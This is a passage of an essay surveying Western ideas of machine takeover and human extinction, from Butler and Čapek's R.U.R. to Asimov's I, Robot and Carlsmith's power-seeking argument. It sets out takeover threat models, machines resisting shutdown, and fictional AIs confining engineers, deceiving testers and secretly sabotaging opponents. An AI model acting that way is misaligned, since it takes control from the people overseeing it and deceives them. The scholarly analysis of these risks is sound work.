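# Intelligence, domination and extinction in Western ideas of AI, from Asimov's I, Robot to Bostrom, Kurzweil and Hinton

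## What is claimed about intelligence, domination and extinction

Western writers have long considered whether machines might become more intelligent than people and then take control of human affairs, perhaps driving humans to extinction. The idea appears in novels, plays and films, in essays by futurists, in academic philosophy and in public warnings by scientists.

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, raised the question in a newspaper letter in 1863. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has raised it in public since 2023. It has also entered the study of international relations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build advanced artificial intelligence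 (AI). Defeat by a rival and war are old dangers. The third is that humans lose control of their future to agents far more intelligent than themselves, which could endanger human survival.

Rendall and colleagues distinguish two levels of machine ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs.

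### Sociotechnical imaginaries

In science and technology studies, a "sociotechnical imaginary" is a picture of a future that technology will bring, which a group or institution shares and which can guide what it does. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term in 2009, at first to describe how a nation's scientific projects express an idea of what the nation is. In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne review 306 papers that use the term and trace how Jasanoff extended it in 2015 to companies, professional societies and social movements. She then defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which rest on a shared understanding of the social order that science and technology can bring about.

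The plain version leaves out the word "desirable" because most people who picture rule by machines dread it. Jasanoff's Harvard STS Program provides a good precedent, since it accepts dystopias as evidence alongside utopias. In its *Methodological Pointers*, the programme cites Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which became an emblem of technology out of control, and the *Godzilla* films, which helped define how people pictured nuclear catastrophe after the war. It also directs researchers to policy reports, political speeches, advertising and the work of public intellectuals. All of these can present the same picture of the future, so one term can cover a novel, a forecast and a government statement.

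The term "imaginary" describes who holds a belief and what they do because of it, not whether the belief is true. For example, a town may share a belief that its river will flood, spend its budget on a wall, and be right about the flood.

According to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision becomes an imaginary only if other people come to share it and start working to make it real. Butler's 1863 letter was therefore not yet an imaginary when the newspaper printed it. The second condition needs a small change for a feared future, because people who share the fear work to prevent that future.

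Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the concept to AI risk. They compare a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would destroy humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms to marginalised communities. They argue that each picture makes the course of the technology look more settled than it is and so narrows the policies that people consider. However, they read only one text for each camp, and people who broadly agree with a manifesto are likely to be less certain than it sounds.

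Fiction fits awkwardly into this scholarship. In a 2017 review for the British Society for Literature and Science, Matthew Paskins finds *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, the book in which Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, "strikingly uninterested" in how culture carries such visions. One chapter mentions that Rwandan schoolchildren performed a skit about computers changing their lives, but doesn't describe what was in it. This gap matters for the study of machine takeover because so much of the material is fiction. A popular film and a government policy may contain the same idea even if the film had no effect on the policy.

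### The chain of inference

Few of the writers set out their reasoning in full, but most of them rely on some version of the same five steps.

1. Greater intelligence: machines come to surpass people at most or all mental tasks.
2. Goals of its own: a machine pursues ends that its makers did not choose, or would no longer choose.
3. Capacity to overcome resistance: the machine can go on pursuing those ends when people try to redirect it or switch it off.
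4. Control over humans: machines come to decide the future in place of people, an event or process that researchers call an AI takeover.
5. Outcome: the machines rule kindly, subjugate people, succeed them or bring about their extinction.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a careful modern version of the argument in 2022, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out its premises. The argument holds that capable, planning systems will become possible by 2070, and that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Some of the deployed systems would then seek power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. Humanity would end up permanently disempowered, which Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe. In this version the danger comes from faults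 in a machine's objectives, and the machine need not feel ambition or hatred.

Greater intelligence is the step with the most support from engineering. Rendall and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next generation. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, report a doubt about the notion of superintelligence. Intelligence includes learning, reasoning, language and creativity, and these may not add up to one quantity that a machine could have more of. One reply is that speed, at least, is measurable, and a mind that had human thoughts a trillion times faster would be superior in a clear sense. Another is that superintelligence may not be needed, because millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might also threaten humanity.

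A machine's ability to overcome human resistance depends as much on the defenders as on the machine. People might monitor AI systems and disable the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that more powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and that people can make safeguards only so reliable.

A machine's control over people settles the future only if it lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that considers it irreversible to activate a superintelligence before solving the problem of its goals. In this view, people could never regain control or change those goals, and the result would almost certainly be the end of civilization and probably of all human life. Extinction requires a separate inference, because a machine in control might kill people, but it might also find them useful or leave them alone. Predicting which it would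 do requires a claim about its goals.

### Four outcomes

Benevolent rule and subjugation are both forms of domination, meaning that machines control what happens to people. Under benevolent rule, machines decide the important questions and people live well. Under subjugation, machines keep people alive on terms they would reject, for instance as servants or prisoners. Succession means that machines replace humans as the leading form of life, which some writers welcome. Extinction is the death of all humans.

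Succession and extinction can happen together, but either can happen without the other. Butler expected machines to become the dominant race and to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. A machine could also kill everyone and then break down, leaving no successor.

Much of the technical literature makes different distinctions. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. They count the first three as failures of humanity to survive, but not the fourth. They would therefore not count a mild machine government as a disaster in their estimates, though it may be exactly what worries a reader who cares about self-government. People who quote different probabilities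 of "doom" may simply be counting different outcomes.

The same authors show how such a probability is built. They reduce the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity, and then look for ways to survive. They find four: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people detect and disable the systems that would. Destruction requires all four to fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each protection works, supposing that the earlier ones have failed, then

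P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄).

If every protection has an even chance of holding, the risk is about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each it falls to 0.16 per cent, and at 20 per cent each it rises to about 41 per cent. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how moderate differences of judgement about each protection produce large differences in the overall risk. Probabilities multiply in the same way in a chain of premises such as Carlsmith's. Listing protections instead of premises shifts the burden of proof, because a sceptic then has to say which protection will hold and how likely it is to do so.

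### Where authors break the chain

Writers depart from this chain of argument at different steps, and some change the steps themselves. For Butler, machines don't need a plan to gain control, because people give it up by coming to depend on them. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have goals fixed by law, but machines still come to govern in his stories. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge, so there would no longer be the two opposing sides that the later steps require.

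Extinction can also happen without a takeover. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by who, if anyone, intended the killing. A state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself may intend it, or nobody may. In the first three of these five cases, people intend the killing, so the AI needs no goals of its own.

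In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series. In a version revised in September 2026, they compared 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk with 87 optimistic ones and traced each clash to its root disagreements, meaning those that do not depend on any other. On average, 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. Present facts made up a larger share, 39 per cent, of all the claims the speakers offered in support.

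The podcast guests thus disagree mostly about the links in the chain. The most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten optimists disputed the link about greater intelligence, seeing no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others disputed the link about goals, arguing that AI would lack the drives that might lead it to harm people because engineers design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. One host chose the guests, and language models classified the arguments, though two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The sample provides little evidence about people who are not invited onto podcasts, who may well disagree more about values.

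### Main works and the outcomes they imagine

| Date | Author and work | Kind of text | Outcome imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" | Newspaper letter | Succession, with people kept like domestic animals |
| 1920 | Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* | Play | Extinction of all but one man, then succession |
| 1950 | Isaac Asimov, *I, Robot* | Linked stories | Benevolent rule |
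| 1951 | Alan Turing, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" | Lecture | Machines take control; the sequel left open |
| 1965 | I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Essay | Machines take over invention, safely if they stay docile |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones, *Colossus* | Novel | Subjugation |
| 1984 | James Cameron, *The Terminator* | Film | Attempted extinction, with human resistance |
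| 1988 | Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* | Futurist book | Succession, welcomed |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Essay | End of the human era, possibly extinction |
| 2000 | Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" | Magazine essay | Possible extinction |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | Futurist book | Merger of people and machines |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Philosophical book | Takeover, with extinction a plausible default |
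| 2023–2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, public warnings | Testimony | Loss of control, possibly extinction |

These famous works are not a representative sample of Western writing, so we cannot infer from them how common each outcome is or whether the chain from intelligence to domination to extinction is peculiarly Western. Answering those questions requires systematic counts and comparisons between countries.

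### What each kind of evidence can show

A story is poor evidence of what will happen, though it does show what its author imagined and, if it sold well, what an audience was willing to imagine. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accepts that fictional AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it yields valid forecasts, because it is above all drama for popular consumption. A plot needs conflict, and a war between people and robots makes a better film than a system that kills everyone as a side effect of some other task. Still, a story can contain an argument, which deserves the same scrutiny as one in a philosophy journal.

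A valid argument shows what follows from its premises, but not necessarily how likely its conclusion is. For example, Critch and Tsimerman say their claim that human survival requires preventing all five kinds of omnicide is a tautology. It is useful as a checklist, but does not show how likely any of the five is.

Hinton knows how neural networks learn, so his opinion carries weight on the pace of AI progress. It carries less weight on how a society would fare among machines that do not yet exist. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, considers the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, so expertise alone does not settle the matter.

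Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts whose combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that the expected date has quickly moved earlier since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. The survey figure reflects opinion about greater intelligence, the first step towards domination and extinction, and does not estimate the chance of either.

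Experiments can show what causes what. A researcher might test whether stories change opinion by randomly assigning viewers to a film about a machine takeover or to another film, then comparing their fears. A researcher might also test how a current AI system behaves by placing it in a simulated office and varying the threat of shutdown. Neither experiment tests a superintelligence directly, because experimenters can work only with systems that exist. Drawing conclusions about a superintelligence from a current system requires a further argument that the two would behave alike.

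## Machines as successors and rebels in fiction before Asimov

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces it to the 1860s, when English writers began to apply Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery. The idea came partly from factories. In 1844 the novelist and future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli had described, with some awe, machines making other machines in Manchester. It also came from Darwin's *The Origin of Species* (1859), because anything that reproduces with small inherited variations, machines included, can in principle evolve. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, so earlier versions may exist in other languages.

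### Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand. His letter "Darwin among the Machines", reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler treats machinery as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. He compares the lever, which he takes to be the ancestor of all machines, with the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and concludes that no plant or animal has ever advanced so fast. In his account, machines are selected for their usefulness to people, as living things are selected by nature. He adds that some machines have useless parts that reveal their descent, and that watches may one day drive clocks to extinction.

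Butler then argues that people are building the creature that will succeed them as ruler of the earth. Every year they give machines more of the self-regulating power "which will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". He expects the machines to surpass people in power and self-control, and he imagines them free of jealousy, greed, ambition and any desire to conquer.

Butler thinks people might be better off as the machines' horses and dogs than they are now, because people treat their own animals fairly well and because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. But he says machines will depend on people only until they can reproduce by themselves, and people are already working towards that because they profit from it. Nor does dependence guarantee good treatment. People depend on sheep and still eat them, though Butler makes the deadpan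 claim that meat-eating has made the lower animals happier. Machines that needed people would have a reason to keep the species going, but much less reason to look after each person.

Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once. If that is impossible, he adds, then our servitude has already begun. This last step is weak, because a country that can't give up wheat is not ruled by it. Butler's evidence is that every day more men spend their lives tending machines, but machines can absorb human labour without deciding anything.

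Butler soon raised an objection himself. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), he argues that it is a mistake to think of machines as separate creatures and to expect their triumph, because they are extra limbs. In his account, the first ape to carry a stick had added to its own body, and a railway train is a limb that many people share. If he is right, machines are not a second species that could take over. Taylor and Dorin find a similar view in the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with synthetic parts.

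### Parasites in *Erewhon*

Butler recalls in the preface to *Erewhon* that the 1863 letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. He enlarged it in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*, and by 1872 he had expanded it into three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". The narrator of *Erewhon* visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machines long ago, and he translates the book that explains why.

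The mood is darker than in the letter. Taylor and Dorin explain that machines now live as parasites on human self-interest. People prefer material gain to spiritual good, so they put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better", without any machine having to intend it. Butler also removes the condition that had made the letter reassuring. He argues that a machine need not give birth to its own kind, since plants need bees to reproduce and most members of an ant colony never breed. If machines build nearly all other machines, machinery as a whole already reproduces.

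He adds a second danger. Because machines make the weak as capable as the strong, natural selection no longer favours strong bodies, and the human body might shrink to a useless remnant, like the leftover parts he had noticed in machines nine years earlier.

The Erewhonian author wants his readers to choose between "much present suffering" and a future in which their own creations gradually supersede them. They would suffer without machines because the population has grown too large to support any other way. He complains that some people would accept being superseded, on the grounds that a horse or a dog lives quite well. Butler had made that argument in his 1863 letter, but the Erewhonian calls such a future dishonourable.

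It is hard to say how much of the argument in *Erewhon*'s chapters on machines Samuel Butler believed. Some reviewers thought he was ridiculing Darwin. He denied it, and told Darwin that his target was the theologian Joseph Butler's 1736 work *The Analogy of Religion*. On that account, the chapters partly demonstrate how far a clever writer can take a bad analogy. They are therefore poor evidence of what he expected to happen, though later readers often took them at face value. Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* when he discussed machines taking control.

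### Succession without a war

Other Victorians also wrote about machines that evolve. Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a learning machine to a Cambridge discussion club. Its brain consisted of wheels joined by bands, and a band tightened whenever its two wheels turned together, so the machine would learn to associate one thing with another. Marshall speculated that such machines might evolve by making slightly varied copies of themselves. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot wrote a dialogue in which evolving machines threaten people with unemployment and physical decline.

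E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, wrote a story about that decline. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. They exchange ideas and grow physically feeble. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine's faults, but eventually it breaks down too, and civilisation collapses. People die because the Machine fails and they can no longer live without it, not because it turns against them.

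American magazines gave the theme a much larger audience in the 1920s and 1930s. "Automata" (1929), by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, carries Butler's reasoning into the far future. His machines learn to service themselves, then to reproduce, and finally to design their own offspring. Wright presents their takeover as the next stage of evolution. Wright's main addition to Butler is self-design, which lets a species change without waiting for chance variations.

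John W. Campbell wrote two stories in which machines build more intelligent machines, with very different results. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and intelligent machines live together in peace until invaders from another solar system attack the Earth. To fight them, the machines build a more intelligent machine, which leads to a still more capable one, until the last of the series drives the invaders off. By then the invaders have killed every human. Before they die, the last two people console themselves that the machines will carry on what humanity began.

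In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a human-like race on another planet builds a thinking machine and sets it the task of making better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after the race so well that its members lose their intelligence and civility and start to worship it. It decides that its presence harms them, and leaves so that they can learn to live without it. Campbell thus imagined a self-improving machine that had complete power over a people and meant them well, but whose care still harmed them. Taylor and Dorin see in these stories of self-design an early form of the later idea of a technological singularity.

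### The revolt in *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, is about artificial workers who exterminate their makers. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, considers it the first science fiction story about a machine uprising. The play introduced the word "robot", which Goode traces to the Slavonic *robota*, meaning forced labour. The 1923 English version, which Standard Ebooks describes as slightly abridged, translates the word more mildly as "worker".

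Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal. Old Rossum, a scientist, discovers a substance that behaves like living matter and tries to make a man out of it to prove that God is unnecessary. He spends ten years on the attempt, and the result lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, sees a business in making artificial workers. He strips out everything that doesn't help with work, such as happiness and the wish to play the piano, because he thinks the best worker is the cheapest. When the play opens, a robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years before, and does the work of two and a half men. It lasts at most about twenty years. Harry Domin, the general manager, predicts that within ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will have to work.

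These early robots are clever and docile. Domin credits them with "an enormously developed intelligence" but no soul. When a visitor, Helena Glory, refuses to believe that his typist Sulla is a robot, he offers to have Sulla cut open as proof, and Sulla agrees. She knows four languages but has no desires that death would frustrate.

The second act takes place ten years later. Workers in America have smashed robots, people have given robots guns to use against the workers, and governments have turned robots into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens of an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Human births have stopped. Dr Gall, the head of the company's physiological department, says people have become superfluous because there are so many robots. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse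 and the governments want larger armies.

Helena, now married to Domin, has also persuaded Gall to make some of the robots more human, hoping that they would understand people better and so could not hate them. Gall secretly altered a few hundred, mainly by increasing what he calls their irritability. One of them, Radius, refuses to work and says he wants to be master over people. Gall examines him by pricking his hand and threatening him with the stamping mill, which destroys faulty robots. Radius trembles and his heart flutters, whereas Sulla had faced the same mill without concern. Helena saves Radius from the mill, and he later leads the attack on the factory.

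The robots form an organisation at Le Havre and seize weapons, radio stations, railways and ships. In their manifesto they call man a parasite and order robots everywhere to kill all humans, preserve the factories and then go back to work. On the company's island, they surround and finally storm the house where the managers have barricaded themselves. They spare only Alquist, the builder, because he works with his hands as they do, and a year later he is the last human alive.

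During the siege the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames his own experiment. Busman, the business manager, points out that Gall altered only about one robot in a million, and blames the number of robots the company made to meet demand. Alquist blames greed and pride. Gall's and Busman's explanations are compatible, since the altered robots could provide leaders and a motive while mass production provided the army. Čapek doesn't fully explain why the unaltered millions follow, though they had always obeyed orders.

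The robots are sterile, and only old Rossum's manuscript explains how to make the living material. The managers plan to trade the manuscript for their lives, but Helena burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory because humans were no longer having children. In the epilogue, the robots report that eight million of them have died in a year and that they cannot make replacements. They beg Alquist for the secret, which he never knew. The only hope is that life may begin again with two of the humanised robots, who protect each other and appear to be in love.

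Taylor and Dorin liken the struggle for the manuscript to a struggle for the robots' DNA. Of the writers they review, only Čapek gives much thought to whether people could keep control of how machines reproduce. His plot also exposes a gap in Butler's case for kind treatment, because the machines' dependence on people protects people only if the machines know about it. Čapek's robots need people to reproduce, as Butler's machines do, but they find this out after they have killed everyone who could help.

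### Two plots and what they require

Later writers often combine two distinct plots. In the succession plot, machines replace people through a process like evolution, by doing more and more of what people used to do. In the revolt plot, an exploited workforce turns on its masters, which is why many critics read robot uprisings as stories about slavery.

The robots in *R.U.R.* are both successors and rebels. Human births stop before the uprising, while the robots are still working and fighting under human orders. Humanity would apparently have died out even if Gall had never altered any robots, though more slowly.

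A revolt does not require superior intelligence, only workers who want something for themselves and have the numbers, weapons and organisation to take it. Čapek's robots claim in their manifesto to be more intelligent than people, but Domin had said much the same of them when they were obedient. They rebelled after Gall changed their temperament. An equally large and well-armed force of human workers could have won the same war.

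Machines need even less to take people's place. Forster's Machine only has to be convenient, and the machines in *Erewhon* only have to be profitable. Superior intelligence matters more in "Automata" and "The Last Evolution", where machines that design better machines quickly surpass people.

The two plots also call for different precautions. Čapek's managers might have prevented the uprising by leaving the robots as docile as Sulla, or by refusing to sell them as soldiers. Neither measure would have restored the birth rate, because obedient robots had made people superfluous by doing their work for them. Butler's only remedy for that problem was to give up the machines.

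## Obedience and machine rule in Asimov's I, Robot

Čapek's managers lost control of their robots after one scientist secretly changed the temperament of a few hundred. In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) imagined a safer design, in which manufacturers build obedience so deeply into a robot's brain that nobody can remove it without making the brain unstable. The book collects nine linked stories that Isaac Asimov, an American writer and biochemist, had published in magazines since 1940. His design prevents a war between robots and people, but machines govern the world by the last story.

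### The Frankenstein complex

Asimov started reading science fiction in the 1930s and soon grew bored with its robots. In a recollection quoted on a University of Michigan page about his books, he blames the influence of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* for the "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which robots destroyed their creator. As someone interested in science, he also resented the moral that people who seek dangerous knowledge must suffer for it.

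Asimov called the attitude behind such stories the Frankenstein complex. An Aberystwyth University page on technophobia quotes his definition, "the unreasoning human fear of robots", and his argument against it. Manufacturers put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers, and Asimov thought they would take the same care with robots. But a robot, unlike a banister, has to judge what counts as harm, and several of Asimov's plots depend on a robot judging it in a way that nobody expected.

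His complaint also fits the Frankenstein films better than Mary Shelley's novel. As the Aberystwyth page points out, her creature turns violent only after its maker abandons it, and her main theme is the responsibility of people who make things.

In "Robbie" (1940), the earliest story, a mother wants to get rid of her daughter's robot nursemaid. She says it has no soul, and she fears that some small part might come loose and send it berserk. Her husband replies that the robot would stop working long before it could hurt anyone, and that nobody can say the same of a human nursemaid. The neighbours side with her, and New York has just banned robots from its streets at night.

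Other writers were also giving robots a better character. In 1939, Eando Binder published "I, Robot", a story about a robot named Adam Link. According to Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), Asimov's publisher reused the title against his wishes.

### The Three Laws of Robotics

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, first set out the rules that every robot in the series follows. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

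1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The order of the Three Laws matters as much as their content. If obedience came first, a robot would have to commit murder if told to. If self-preservation came before obedience, a robot could refuse the dangerous work that people mainly buy robots to do.

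The First Law forbids a robot to harm humans and requires it to protect them from harm. The duty to protect causes most of the trouble in the stories, because it gives a robot a reason to interfere with anyone who takes a risk. Jack Williamson had already imagined robots that protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do.

### A robot stuck between two laws

"Runaround" takes place on Mercury in 2015. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun, and without it they will die of heat within days. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. After five hours Speedy has not returned, and Donovan's radio readings show the robot running in circles around the pool. When the men reach Speedy, he is staggering and singing Gilbert and Sullivan.

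Powell works out that two laws have reached a balance. The laws act on a robot's brain as forces of different strengths, which he calls potentials. Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer has given him an unusually strong Third Law. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, and the danger grows as he gets closer. Let O be the strength of the order and S(r) the strength of self-preservation at a distance r from the danger. Speedy advances while O is greater than S(r) and retreats while O is smaller. He can therefore get no closer than the distance r* at which

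O = S(r*).

All the points at that distance form a rough circle, and he runs round it indefinitely.

The men first try to drive Speedy out by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which releases more carbon monoxide in the heat. This raises S, but that only moves the point of balance. Speedy backs away, then drifts back to his circle when the gas disperses. Powell then walks out into sunlight that would soon kill him and calls for help. The First Law overrides the other two, so Speedy carries him to the shade. The men then send Speedy to a different pool with an urgent order, and he fetches the selenium in 42 minutes.

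Speedy endangers two people, though he has no mechanical fault and no wish to disobey. This happens because his makers protected an expensive product and Donovan phrased an order carelessly. Donovan also never told him that lives depended on the selenium, and the First Law can make a robot prevent only the harm it recognises.

The First Law can also override a human order, as an older robot in the story shows. Its makers had tried to calm the public by giving such models "good, healthy slave complexes" and forbidding them to move without a rider. When Powell is in danger, the robot comes after him without a rider and ignores his order to stay away.

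### Superior robots and inferior masters

Intelligence and rank become the main subject in "Reason". Powell and Donovan assemble a robot, QT-1 or "Cutie", to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. Cutie doesn't believe they made him. He begins with his own existence, which he can't doubt because he thinks, and then compares himself with the engineers. He sees that they are soft, lose consciousness every day and get their energy inefficiently from food, while he is strong, always awake and almost perfectly efficient. He argues that no being can create another superior to itself, so the engineers cannot have created him. He concludes that the station's energy converter did, calls it the Master and persuades the other robots to worship it.

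The argument is valid, and Cutie is superior in the ways he lists. His mistake is to assume that a maker can't produce something better than itself, and no evidence changes his mind. When the engineers build another robot in front of him, he says they merely put together parts that the Master had created. When they refer him to the library, he says the Master supplied the books for creatures too simple to reason. Powell complains that logic can prove anything if you choose the right postulates. Cutie is highly intelligent but wrong about nearly everything outside the station.

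He then takes control, barring the engineers from the control room, posting robots at their door and promising them food, clothing and shelter for as long as they live. The First Law evidently doesn't stop him from confining them. The engineers are terrified because an electron storm is coming, and a small error in the beam would burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. Cutie keeps the beam in focus throughout the storm, better than Powell has ever seen anyone do it.

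Powell decides that the laws have worked after all. Protecting people ranks above obeying them, and Cutie can control the beam more safely than the humans can, so he has to keep them away from the controls. Powell says that Cutie's beliefs make no difference, and even suggests that Cutie train other new robots and teach them his religion. But Cutie doesn't think that Earth exists, so he can't be trying to protect its inhabitants. Either the First Law guides him without his knowing it, or the engineers were lucky that the Master's will was to keep the dials level, which was also what Earth needed.

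"Little Lost Robot" is about whether a superior robot would resent its masters. Scientists at a research base in space sometimes work in gamma radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but destroys a robot's brain. Ordinary robots kept rushing in to rescue them. On government orders, the manufacturer secretly supplied the base with robots, called Nestors, whose First Law forbids them to harm people but doesn't require them to prevent harm. An irritated physicist insults one of them and tells it to go and lose itself. It hides among 62 ordinary robots that look identical to it.

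Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robopsychologist, would rather destroy all 63 robots than let the modified one escape. She argues that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, and that robots are superior to people physically and to some extent mentally. In her view, only the First Law makes them "slavish", and without it a robot would kill the first person who tried to give it an order. Peter Bogert, a mathematician, replies that she has a Frankenstein complex, Asimov's term for an irrational fear of robots, though he admits it has some justification. The plot largely vindicates Calvin, the leading expert on robots, over the complacent Bogert.

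She also explains how a Nestor could kill without breaking its weakened law. It could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight before it hit him. Once the weight was falling, gravity would be doing the harm, and the robot could decide not to intervene.

Calvin runs three tests to find the missing robot:

- A weight falls towards a man, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. All 63 robots rush forward each time, because the missing one copies the others.
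- She warns the robots that deadly electric cables now lie between them and the man. She expects only the missing robot to sit still, but none of them moves. It has persuaded the rest that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody.
- She sits under the weight herself and tells the robots that deadly gamma rays block the way. The rays are really harmless infrared. Only the missing robot has learned to tell the two apart, so it starts forward before it remembers that the others can't.

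The exposed robot lunges at Calvin, and the physicist destroys it with real gamma rays. The second test may be more disturbing than the attack, because sixty-two robots with the complete First Law watched a man in apparent danger and did not help him. Another robot had given them a plausible argument for doing nothing.

Calvin blames resentment, but the order to stay lost could also explain what the robot does. Its last words include boasts about its intelligence and contempt for a weak, slow master, as she would predict, but it also says it must not disobey the order. Bogert had argued that hiding among identical robots was simply a clever way to carry out that order. If the laws can vary in strength, as they do in "Runaround", a forceful enough order could overcome a weakened First Law without any resentment, and Calvin herself worries that this is happening.

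Susan Calvin's premise that "all normal life" resents domination needs support before it can apply to machines. Animals that resisted control may have left more offspring, but nobody bred robots for resistance. Čapek's robot Sulla is unconcerned about being destroyed, and Asimov's later Machines have no personality and so cannot resent anyone.

### Machines that run the economy

Calvin thinks robots would be good at government. In "Evidence" a politician named Stephen Byerley wins an election despite rumours that he is a robot. He answers them by punching a heckler, though Calvin points out that the First Law would allow this if the heckler were also a robot. She tells Byerley that a robot would make the best possible civil executive, incapable of tyranny or corruption. He later becomes the first World Co-ordinator, and nobody ever finds out whether he was a robot.

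In "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950, Stephen Byerley has governed the world for eight years. Four computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. War, famine and unemployment have ended. Nobody has to follow the Machines' advice, but people do because it works.

Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel makes 20,000 tons too much, a Mexican canal falls two months behind schedule and a Spanish mercury mine produces too little. Waste in the Eastern Region is still less than a tenth of one per cent of production, but it used to be nearer a thousandth. Byerley fears that people will lose faith in the Machines and return to war, and he and Calvin go through the possible causes.

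1. The Machines may be faulty. The manufacturer's research director says they correct themselves, but no human can check them. Mathematicians built a brain, used it to design a more complicated one and repeated the process through ten steps. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel, it answers: "The matter admits of no explanation."
2. Someone may have fed them false data. But a Machine compares each figure with everything else it knows and rejects what doesn't fit.
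3. Managers may be ignoring good advice. Byerley settles on this explanation, because members of the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine group of powerful businessmen, were involved in most of the failures. He plans to outlaw the society.
4. Calvin replies that disobedience wouldn't cause errors. A Machine learns how far each manager tends to depart from its advice and adjusts the advice to compensate, so that even his disobedience produces the best result.
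5. She concludes that the Machines caused the failures on purpose. Each failure has weakened an opponent. The canal's engineer has resigned, the owner of an iodine plant has lost his business and now works for a competitor, and the mining company is selling out.

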